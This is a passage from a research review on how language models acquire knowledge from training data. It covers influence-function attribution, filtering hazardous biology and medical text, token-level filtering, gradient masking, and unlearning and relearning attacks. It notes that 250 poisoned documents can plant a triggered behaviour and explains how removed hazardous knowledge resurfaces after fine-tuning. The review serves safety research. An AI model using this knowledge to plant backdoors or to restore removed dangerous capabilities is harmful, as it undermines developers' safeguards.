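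Many of the influential passages supported a good guess. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. The model may have linked the first name with Ethiopia. For a question about a man's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a likely answer. Some results were irrelevant, such as a podcast about comics for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

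For facts whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top results stated the fact, and about another 40% mentioned at least part of one entity's name. The share that stated the fact was lower for the most common facts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these facts early, so another passage stating them hardly changes the finished model. A passage with a low score may therefore still have contributed a lot when the model first trained on it. They also found that larger and longer-trained models relied more on passages that stated the fact.

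### Facts and procedures

Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to study reasoning in two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The smaller model's mathematical questions involved two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and finding the slope of a line through two points. The larger model answered the slope questions and solved linear equations.

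The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger one's. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, a search of the 5 million documents found at least one step of the solution in a document outside the top 500, so missing answers don't explain the low figures for mathematics.

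Many of the influential documents for the slope questions instead showed how to calculate a slope. One was a short JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line from two points, and another was an exam question with the formula as its answer. Documents like these were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. The researchers found only 20 distinct documents of this kind, 7 with code and 13 with equations. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, also made up a far larger share of the top results than of the training data.

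The same documents tended to help with different slope questions. In the smaller model, their scores for one slope question had an average correlation of 0.32 with their scores for another, compared with 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. To check whether similar wording caused this, the researchers wrote control questions that looked like the slope questions but required no calculation, such as one that gives a line's slope and then asks for it. The correlation between these and the real slope questions was 0.05. Wording and layout still had some effect, and Ruis and colleagues conclude that such similarities explain most of the correlation for linear equations.

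The influence was spread very widely. The top 5% of the documents with positive scores held only about 20% of the positive influence. If half of the 5 million scores were positive, that means 125,000 documents for a fifth of the total. For mathematical questions that the models answered correctly, influence within the top 500 fell with rank r roughly as

$$I(r)\propto r^{-0.36}$$

The 100th-ranked document therefore had almost a fifth of the influence of the top-ranked one, and the top ten together had only about 7% of the influence of the top 500. Ruis and colleagues caution that these percentages may mean little, because negative scores could cancel out much of the positive influence.

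Individual documents usually had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, per unit of information in the answer. This fits the idea that a model learns a procedure from many documents, each contributing a little. But the 5 million documents were only a sample of the pretraining data, and the models might instead have learned from a few very influential documents outside that sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such basic arithmetic, and the consistent influence scores across slope questions support their view.

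The scores for individual documents are much less certain. For one slope question, the document scored as most influential was a page about a lunar eclipse in 1946. The two models trained on the same data, but their scores for the same question had an average correlation of 0.02. The models may have learned from different documents, or errors in the scores may have hidden much of the overlap. In either case, a list of influential documents for one model is of little use for identifying those for another.

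### Scoring kinds of documents

Averaging can make noisy scores more useful. If the errors are independent, the average of 10,000 scores has one-hundredth the error of a single score. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) averaged scores to find out which kinds of text support social reasoning in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. They considered scores for single documents too unreliable to interpret.

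The researchers sorted the training documents by 24 topics, such as health or literature, and 24 formats, such as news articles or tutorials, which gave 576 groups. They took 10,000 documents from each group, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 5.68 million. They scored every document with TrackStar, then averaged the scores in each group. The whole project used about 37,000 hours on high-end AI chips. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), such a study also requires a model with public training data, so that researchers can confirm which documents it trained on.

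The researchers compared four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA asks about people's feelings, intentions and likely reactions, while the others cover scientific reasoning, scientific knowledge and knowledge of the social sciences. Technical documentation had the most positive influence on the other three tests. For SocialIQA, the most influential group of documents was customer support about literature, which consists mostly of short questions and answers from book clubs. This group's average score was 16 standard deviations above the mean of all the groups.

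That group has only about 34,000 documents in the whole corpus, while academic writing on science and technology has 44 million. A high average means that a typical document in the group has a large effect, but the group's total contribution also depends on its size. Matlin and colleagues took equal samples from each group so that they could measure rare kinds of text. Their map therefore shows which kind of document helps most on average, not where the model learned most of the skill.

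To check the scores, the researchers used unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge. For each topic, they made the model unlearn the 200 documents with the most influence on a test and, in a separate run, 200 random documents from the same topic. They repeated this three times for all 24 topics and compared the losses in accuracy:

| Test | Median extra loss from influential documents, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
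|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Scientific knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Knowledge of the social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Scientific reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The check clearly supports the scores only for SocialIQA, where the effect is small compared with the model's original accuracy of 80%. For scientific reasoning, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage. Matlin and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring topic was sometimes not the one that did the most damage when unlearned. They report that unlearning also had selective effects in two other open models, although different kinds of text mattered in each.

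Even the SocialIQA result doesn't mean that 200 documents taught the model 1.6 points' worth of social reasoning, because unlearning them pushes the model away from whatever they have in common with millions of others. Training a new model without those 200 would probably make no measurable difference. Matlin and colleagues say that the check supports claims about groups of documents but doesn't identify individual documents that caused the skill.

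### Can attribution show how few documents are enough?

Attribution can show which kinds of document help a model learn a skill, but it is a poor way to find out how many documents the skill requires. More accurate scores would not solve this, because an influence score measures the effect of removing one document while keeping all the others.

A document's influence can change even when the number of documents needed to teach a skill stays the same. Suppose a model needs 250 documents to learn a skill and its corpus contains 500 that teach it. Removing any one leaves 499, so the model still learns the skill and each document has an influence of zero. If the corpus contained exactly 250, removing any one would prevent the model from learning the skill, so each document would have a large influence.

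Real learning curves are smoother, but redundancy still hides most of the effect. In Kandpal and colleagues' data, accuracy on trivia rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in relevant documents. If the documents caused this rise, removing one of n would lower accuracy by about

$$\frac{10}{n\ln 10}\ \text{points}$$

With 10,000 documents, each one has an effect of 0.00043 points on accuracy, which adds up to 4.3 points. But cutting the number of documents from 10,000 to 10 would lower accuracy by 30 points, so adding up the scores for single documents would miss most of the documents' combined effect.

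Only a removal experiment can show whether a group of documents was necessary or merely helpful, and such experiments take a lot of computation even for tiny models. Dai and colleagues needed about 5,700 hours of processor time to check their attributions by retraining models with 67 million parameters. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studied models for tabular data and used synthetic training data, which made it possible to record where each example came from. It found that an example's apparent connection to a behaviour, its effect in retraining and the stability of its score were related but distinct. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of attribution can give an incomplete picture.

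Sampling can also miss the documents that teach a rare skill. Matlin and colleagues studied 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in the corpus, or about 0.45%. If 250 documents taught a skill, a random sample of that size would contain about one of them on average and would have a 32% chance of containing none. TrackStar avoids this by scoring every passage, but its corpus had only 160 billion tokens, about a hundredth of what recent open-weight models train on.

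*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is most useful for explaining why certain examples had an effect, since the examples that most influenced a model in the past aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Researchers could also use attribution to find documents for an injection experiment. They could take pages like the 20 that showed how to calculate a slope, add different numbers of them to a corpus that has none, and measure how many a model needs before it can solve new problems.

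## How complete data filtering must be

A developer who wants a model to lack certain knowledge can remove the documents that teach it before pretraining starts. No filter finds all of them, and even a catch rate that sounds excellent can leave a lot of text behind. With N unwanted documents and a catch rate of c, the number left is

$$N_{\text{left}}=N(1-c)$$

For a corpus with one million documents on an unwanted subject, this gives:

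| Catch rate | Documents left | Average distance between them in a run of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 | 1.5 billion tokens |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 15 billion tokens |
| 99.975% | 250 | 60 billion tokens |

These remainders are all large enough to matter by some measure. Souly and colleagues taught models a triggered behaviour with 250 documents. Gaber and colleagues' small models learned most of what they would learn about an invented fact from 300 short statements. The range is wider for skills, from 64 problems, each repeated often, to teach arithmetic with zero, to 100,000 transcripts for talkie to become modestly successful at repairing software.

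The comparison is loose, mainly because the million documents cover a whole subject, while each threshold concerns a single fact, behaviour or skill. If the subject consists of 20,000 equally common facts and each document states 20 of them, each fact appears in 1,000 documents. A filter that catches 99% of the documents then leaves about 10 statements of each fact, far below 300. But facts are not equally common, and one that appears in every fifth document would still appear in 2,000 documents after filtering.

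The documents a filter misses are unlikely to be a random sample. A search for technical terms easily finds research papers but may miss an explanation in plain words or another language. Clear tutorials that slip through could teach a model more than the same number of typical documents, and passing mentions could teach it much less. The spacing of the missed documents in the training data also matters, since a model may forget most of one before it reaches the next.

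Even a filter that catches 100% of the documents it targets might not be enough for some skills. Misra and Mahowald's models handled a rare grammatical construction after the researchers had removed every example they could find from the training data, because related patterns remained. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from documents that a filter has classified as harmless.

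### What talkie knows about Roosevelt

talkie's developers intended to train it only on text from before 1931. Yet when a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and which important laws he had signed, the model named Franklin D. Roosevelt. It gave his term as 1933 to 1937 and listed three laws from the New Deal, his programme against the Depression. Levine and colleagues present this as a sign of imperfect filtering.

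The answer from talkie is partly wrong. Roosevelt stayed in office until 1945, and the answer dates the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, although both became law in 1933. But the names are right, and the model could hardly have produced them from older text.

Recent text can get past a filter based on publication date, even though a date ought to be easier to check than a subject. A library record may give the wrong year, or an old book may include a newer introduction. If 0.01% of talkie's 260 billion training tokens were too recent, that would be 26 million tokens, or about 19,000 average web documents. The actual amount is unknown, so we can't use talkie to estimate how many documents a model needs to learn a fact.

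Prominent facts are probably the first to leak through a filter. Almost any American newspaper from the mid-1930s that slipped through would mention Roosevelt, so many different filtering mistakes could teach the model his name. The model would see less prominent facts from those years far less often.

### Filtering out sensitive biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of filtering against dangerous knowledge. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. Testing for truly dangerous knowledge would itself be risky, so they used a published set of questions on related but harmless topics, such as virology and laboratory techniques.

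The filter has two stages. The first uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, chosen from those a language model extracted from 15,231 papers on these topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus. The rest go to the second stage, a small classifier trained to tell sensitive biology from ordinary biology and general text. Creating and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

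In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document that had at least two listed terms. This removed about 34.5 million of the 410 million documents in the main pretraining corpus, or 8.42%. Other versions used the classifier either throughout training or only in the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more scientific text. Every model trained on the same number of tokens.

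Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original proxy questions, so the researchers dropped questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone. In a second test, they did not show the model the options side by side and instead checked which answer it gave the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

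| Filter | Proxy questions, options shown | Proxy questions, options not shown | General knowledge, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the last stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

Filtering brought the models down to about the level of guessing when the answer options weren't shown, but it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing when they were. Some of the remaining advantage may come from clues in the options that the screening missed. Filtering hardly changed the models' general knowledge.

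The filter achieved this with a catch rate well below what the 250-document result seems to require. On two sets of labelled test documents, the blocklist caught about 98% of the unwanted ones, which would leave 20,000 out of a million. Nobody measured the rate on the real corpus, and it could be lower there because most of the unwanted test documents came from the same collection of papers as the blocklist or were rewritten versions of those papers. The most likely explanation for the filter's success is that the questions cover hundreds of separate facts, so the missed documents contained few statements of each.

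The filtered models' ignorance was also fairly durable. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on papers about the unwanted topics, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. However, filtering did not stop the models from using information in their prompts. They did well when the prompt included a paper's abstract along with a question about it.

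Casper and colleagues, however, cite a report that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. They add that developers rarely publish how much data they removed, which makes it hard to tell why some filters work and others fail. They conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole scientific field gives more lasting protection than removing a niche topic.

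### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is unwanted. But models can learn from even short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up some basic French from brief French passages in English documents. They tested whether filtering individual tokens works better.

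They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and wanted to preserve related fields such as biology. To label tokens as medical, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into features, many of which match recognisable concepts. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and the label could then spread to neighbouring tokens. They then used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute. It reads the text on both sides of each token, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing.

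Rathi and Radford either left medical tokens in the text but never trained the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder so that the model never saw them. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for replacing tokens. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams.

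The classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens. Those labels contained errors too, so the 11% is not a true miss rate. When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Each further increase did less additional harm.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to remove anything even slightly suspicious. Rathi and Radford found that this brought larger models closer to having little medical knowledge but good general knowledge, presumably because larger models can learn the wanted material from the smaller amount left. This filtering also made the models somewhat worse at everything.

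### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Another approach is to accept that some unwanted text will get through and control where in the network the model stores what it learns from that text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and delete that part after training. They call their version selective gradient masking.

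They tested this on a model with 64 million parameters that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the unwanted subject. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 heads that make up the attention part and 64 of the 2,048 units in the MLP part. Training then treated each text according to its label:

- **Text labelled as Spanish.** The model uses all its parameters to predict the text, but the training step changes only the reserved ones.
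- **Text labelled with confidence as English.** The reserved parameters are switched off, so the others learn to work without them.
- **All other text.** Training proceeds normally. This group includes most of the English and any Spanish that the labelling missed.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

Missed Spanish text can change any parameter, but it mostly changes the parameters reserved for Spanish. These already contain much of what the model knows about Spanish, so further Spanish text affects them most. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly texts in each language affected each group of parameters.

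To find out how much Spanish still reached the rest of the network, they trained ordinary models on the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish. This let them convert any loss on Spanish text into an equivalent number of ordinary Spanish tokens. When the labelling missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the model ended up knowing as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens. The ratio of these numbers is the leakage:

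$$\text{leakage}=\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.7\%$$

An ordinary filter has 100% leakage by definition, because the model learns normally from every token the filter misses. A filter alone would have to catch about 99.87% of the 718 million Spanish tokens to leave only 965,000. With masking, catching 80% had the same effect.

Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed below 2% even when the labelling missed 40% of the Spanish. These models are tiny, though, and Spanish is very easy to tell from English. The researchers also chose the missed texts at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss texts that look unlike typical unwanted ones. The reserved parameters might absorb less from those texts.

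Masking had a smaller advantage over filtering in a test with natural labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology by masking. An unfiltered model would need about 1% of the computing to know as much biology as the masked model, and 4% to 5% to know as much as models trained on filtered text. Masking also made learning general knowledge about 5% less efficient.

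Instead of filtering out sensitive data, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each sensitive subject its own small add-on module. A developer can switch the modules on or off after a single training run, so vetted researchers can use the model for virology while others can't. When only part of the sensitive data was labeled, this method removed the unwanted abilities far better than filtering did.

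### Do larger models need better filters?

Souly and colleagues found that roughly the same number of documents could teach a triggered behaviour to models of very different sizes. Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need more accurate filters, and the arithmetic supports this. If a corpus grows tenfold and its share of unwanted documents stays the same, one million unwanted documents become ten million, and a filter must catch 99.9975% of them instead of 99.975% to leave only 250.

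Measurements of filtering, including Rathi and Radford's, seem to show the opposite. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on removed subjects widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data harmed predictions about viral proteins more in larger models.

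Much of the conflict comes from how these studies measured filtering. They compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one of the same size, and the gap between the two can widen while both improve. Maiwald and colleagues scored how well protein models ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 and the filtered model's by 0.071, so the filter appeared more effective at the larger size even though the filtered model had become more capable.

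The same can be shown for compute slowdown. Suppose that loss on the unwanted subject falls with training compute C as aC^(−β) for unfiltered models and more slowly, as a′C^(−β′), for filtered ones. Finding the compute at which an unfiltered model has the same loss gives

$$\text{slowdown}=\left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/\beta}C^{\,1-\beta'/\beta}$$

The slowdown grows with compute whenever β′ is smaller than β, but the filtered model's loss keeps falling as long as β′ is above zero. If β is 0.1 and β′ is 0.05, using 100 times as much compute makes the slowdown 10 times larger and still cuts the filtered model's loss by about 21%. Whether a model is safe to release depends on what it can do, and its capabilities may keep increasing even as the slowdown grows.

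The two bodies of work also removed or added different kinds of material. Souly and colleagues' documents all taught one simple rule that nothing else in the corpus contradicted. Medicine and virology consist of many thousands of facts, and the text a filter misses is spread across them. A larger model may therefore learn one item that the missed documents often repeat and still fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart in the field. The fixed number is the better guide for a developer worried about a single recipe, while the scaling results are more relevant to one worried about expertise in a field, provided that the filtered model's own scores are reported along with the gap.

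Neither result has been tested at the size of the largest current models. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become more effective with scale and then less effective, if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering. A direct test would leave a known number of documents about an invented skill in a filtered corpus, keep that number constant as the model and corpus grow, and record at which sizes the model can perform the skill.

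### The costs of removing too much

A filter makes a false negative when it keeps an unwanted document and a false positive when it removes a harmless one. Most filters give each document a score, so a developer can reduce false negatives by lowering the score needed for removal, but this increases false positives. When the unwanted subject is rare, catching most of it can mean removing many more harmless documents than unwanted ones. For example, in a corpus of one billion documents, one million of them unwanted, a filter that catches 99% of the unwanted documents and flags 1% of the rest removes 990,000 unwanted documents and about 10 million harmless ones.

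O'Brien and colleagues deliberately accepted many false positives. Only 58% and 44% of the documents the blocklist flagged in their two test sets were actually unwanted. The proportion must be lower on the web, because unwanted documents made up more than a third of the second test set, far more than in any web corpus. A version of the filter with a more lenient classifier removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth as many as the blocklist alone.

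Some of the two-stage filter's mistakes are easy to understand, such as removing a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Others are stranger, such as removing a programmers' discussion about making compiled software harder to reverse-engineer.

Average scores on general tests can hide losses in neighbouring fields. On Wikipedia, Shilov and colleagues compared a filter that removed only biology articles with a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They estimated how much less computing an unfiltered model would need to match each result:

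| Method | Biology | Neighbouring fields | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology filter | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Strict filter | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% less | 38% less | 5% less |

The strict filter reduced the models' knowledge of biology barely more than the narrow filter did, but it greatly reduced their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Both filters improved the models' general knowledge because the models trained on other articles instead.

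Broad filters do less harm when the unwanted material is largely unrelated to the rest of the training data. Maiwald and colleagues compared a filter for proteins from viruses that infect humans with one for all viral proteins and their close relatives. The broad filter removed 42 times as many proteins and, in a model with 650 million parameters, raised the loss on viral proteins about 1.6 times as much. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

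Filtering can also make it harder to teach a model which questions to refuse. *Mark, Don't Erase*, a 2026 paper on dual-use knowledge, argues that a model refuses more precisely when it has learned the hazardous material well.

 The method in *Mark, Don't Erase* therefore keeps hazardous sentences in the training text and puts a special marker in front of each.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering's effect on refusal training depends on how the filter works. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model that had seen placeholders instead of medical tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests noticeably more often. The model whose training data had whole medical documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model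 can learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, which requires no medical knowledge. But such a model can't easily tell one removed subject from another, so a developer could not train it to discuss neurology while refusing questions about infectious disease.

Filtering out toxic text doesn't leave a model unfamiliar with toxic language, because the words in an insult also appear in harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

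## How little data brings removed knowledge back

A model can fail every question on a subject and still be close to answering them correctly. The amount of fine-tuning data needed to bring back removed or missing knowledge helps show how close. If a few examples restore much more than they contain, the knowledge was hidden rather than erased.

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people relearn seemingly forgotten material faster than they first learned it. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in speech-recognition models that trained on one language and then switched to another. After about 4,000 training steps in French, a model first trained on German did hardly better on German speech than on shuffled audio. Yet models relearned a lost first language 14% faster than models that had never trained on it. The speedup was small,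 so the models had lost most of the language.

### Taught facts and held-out facts

Suppose a model has learned randomly chosen birth years for 1,000 invented people and correctly answers 90% of four-choice questions about them. A developer applies an unlearning method to all 1,000 birth years, and accuracy drops to 25%, the level expected from guessing. A tester then fine-tunes the model on 800 of the birth years (the taught facts) and asks about the other 200 (the held-out facts).

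Because the years are random, the 800 taught facts contain no information about the other 200. If the unlearning had erased everything, the model would still be guessing and would get about 50 of the 200 right. Suppose it gets 155 right, or 77.5%. If a is the accuracy and the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, the fraction it knows is

$$k=\frac{a-0.25}{0.75}=\frac{0.775-0.25}{0.75}=0.7$$

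The model therefore retains 140 of the held-out facts. Choosing the right one of four options takes 2 bits, so 280 bits of information about these people must have survived the unlearning. A tester can check this by giving the same fine-tuning to a model that was never trained on these people. If that model's accuracy also rises well above 25%, the facts were not independent.

Deeb and Roger (2024) introduced this test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They objected that relearning speed has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers after 500 examples, the tester can't tell whether that is fast enough to prove the knowledge was still there. Testing on held-out facts avoids this problem because no amount of training on the taught facts should teach the model the held-out ones.

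Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, a model that had really lost the fact should have ended up with parameters that were not predictably different. In symbols, the mutual information between the answer Y and the parameters after unlearning, U(θ), is zero:

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

Deeb and Roger mainly tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on four sets of questions. Three covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, academic subjects, and sensitive topics such as biology and cybersecurity. The fourth covered random birthdays they taught the model by fine-tuning. Each run had 628 taught items and 157 held-out ones. They applied unlearning to plain sentences but tested with multiple-choice questions, since a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

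They tried three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the unwanted facts and better on ordinary text. RMU pushes the model's internal state towards a random direction whenever the unwanted subject comes up. The last method trains the model on wrong answers. To score them, Deeb and Roger calculated

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

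For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. Even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on other material to 25%, retraining still brought back much of what the model knew about the years.

For the birthdays, by contrast, gradient difference and training on wrong answers brought the recovery rate below 35%, although it remained high with RMU. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so the facts were close to independent of each other. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post about the study, that the first version of this dataset gave some people two birthdays, and that the apparent removal emerged only after the error was fixed. Tests that first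 teach a model invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is.

A high score on held-out facts is strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but a low score doesn't prove that it is gone. Each fact might be hidden in a separate part of the network, so that recovering one doesn't recover the others. The discussion under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* raises the possibility that a model recalls the facts only when the prompt contains a password. Skills are harder to test than facts, because practice on some programming problems teaches a model to solve others.

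### Why unlearned facts come back together

Unlearning often damages parts of the model that many facts rely on. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, illustrate this with the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". A model could make "Paris" less likely by losing the fact, by losing the meaning of "capital", or by no longer predicting an answer after "is". By their measure, unlearning this sentence disrupted "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly as the sentence itself. Retraining on any group of similar facts repairs the shared parts, which also brings back the other unlearned facts.

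Sondej and Yang ran 50 unlearning attempts and retrained the model after each one. Unlearning generally lasted if it happened before the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but retraining usually reversed any that happened later. Their method, CIR, therefore removes from each update the patterns of internal activity that many texts share, so that the update mainly affects what is specific to the unwanted fact.

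Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, reached a similar diagnosis. They split the model's internal activity into directions and ranked these by variance, meaning how much the activity differs from text to text along each one. Older methods mostly changed the few directions with the highest variance. In a simplified model of training, the fraction of a change that T steps of retraining reverse is

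$$R\approx 1-e^{-c\sigma^2T}$$

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, retraining that reverses 90% of the change along the first reverses only 2.3% along the second. Xiao and colleagues therefore exclude the high-variance directions when they calculate how far unlearning has progressed, which pushes the method to change the others. They call this MCU. The table shows accuracy on held-out facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, after unlearning and then after retraining on the taught facts:

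| Method | Years of events | Sensitive biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4% | 64.0% | 57.6% |
| RMU | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 28.7%, then 54.6% |
| CIR | 32.7%, then 39.4% | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 20.2%, then 37.2% |
| CIR with MCU | 25.9%, then 30.9% | 22.8%, then 26.4% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |

If guessing scores 25%, retraining restored 64% to 91% of the original model's advantage over guessing after RMU, but only 4% to 20% after CIR and MCU were used together. The combination also reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test less, from 65.1% to about 64%, while RMU reduced it to between 45.5% and 56.8%. The combination is a large improvement on the methods of 2024, although Xiao and colleagues did not test some other ways of recovering knowledge, such as cleverly worded prompts.

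Other recent methods have had mixed results. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the training program updates each matrix of parameters. After further training on a tenth of the removed data, a model unlearned with the best version of this method revealed little more than a model never trained on the data. But *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood fine-tuning. Applying its update again restored part of the unlearning, which helps only a developer who still controls the model. In the small networks studied in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), even unrelated fine-tuning brought erased content back, and the parameters moved almost straight back along the path they had taken during the erasure.

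Some unlearning methods suppress facts only in the wording used during unlearning. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) examined unlearned models that seemed to match a model retrained without the facts. When the facts were reworded, the unlearned models' loss was on average 2.82 lower than that of a model that had never learned them, which means they assigned the facts roughly 17 times as much probability.

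### Identical answers, different relearning costs

A model can relearn removed knowledge faster than a model that never had it, even if the two gave almost the same answers before retraining. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model improved much faster. A randomly initialized network trained to make the same predictions learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the bilingual model's advantage must have come from what its parameters still held.

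Lee and colleagues tried to make unlearning more durable. They first applied an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a fresh network to imitate the resulting model. The fresh network learned the wanted abilities but few traces of the unwanted ones. A variant that uses less compute partly scrambles the old parameters instead of starting again. At its strongest, it was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. This comparison comes from experiments on small models and simple subjects (Korean, and multiplication and division).

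### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

The effects of filtering generally last longer than those of unlearning. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model unlearned with RMU regained its knowledge of biology after 13 million tokens of biology text, while models trained with strict filtering or selective gradient masking each needed 92 million. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) asked whether a developer could do better than filtering alone by also using the removed documents to train the model against the subject.

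The experiment used medicine as a harmless stand-in. A classifier ranked educational web pages by medical content, and the highest-ranked pages, which contained 20% of the tokens, were removed. The model trained normally on the rest, but after every 50 steps it took one suppression step on pages from the most medical 5%. In a suppression step, the training program calculates the usual gradient but moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which makes medical text harder to predict. The ordinary training between these steps repairs most of the damage to other subjects. The suppression steps add about 2% to the compute.

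To measure relearning cost, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical research text, until its loss on unseen PubMed text matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size. The figures are in millions of tokens:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
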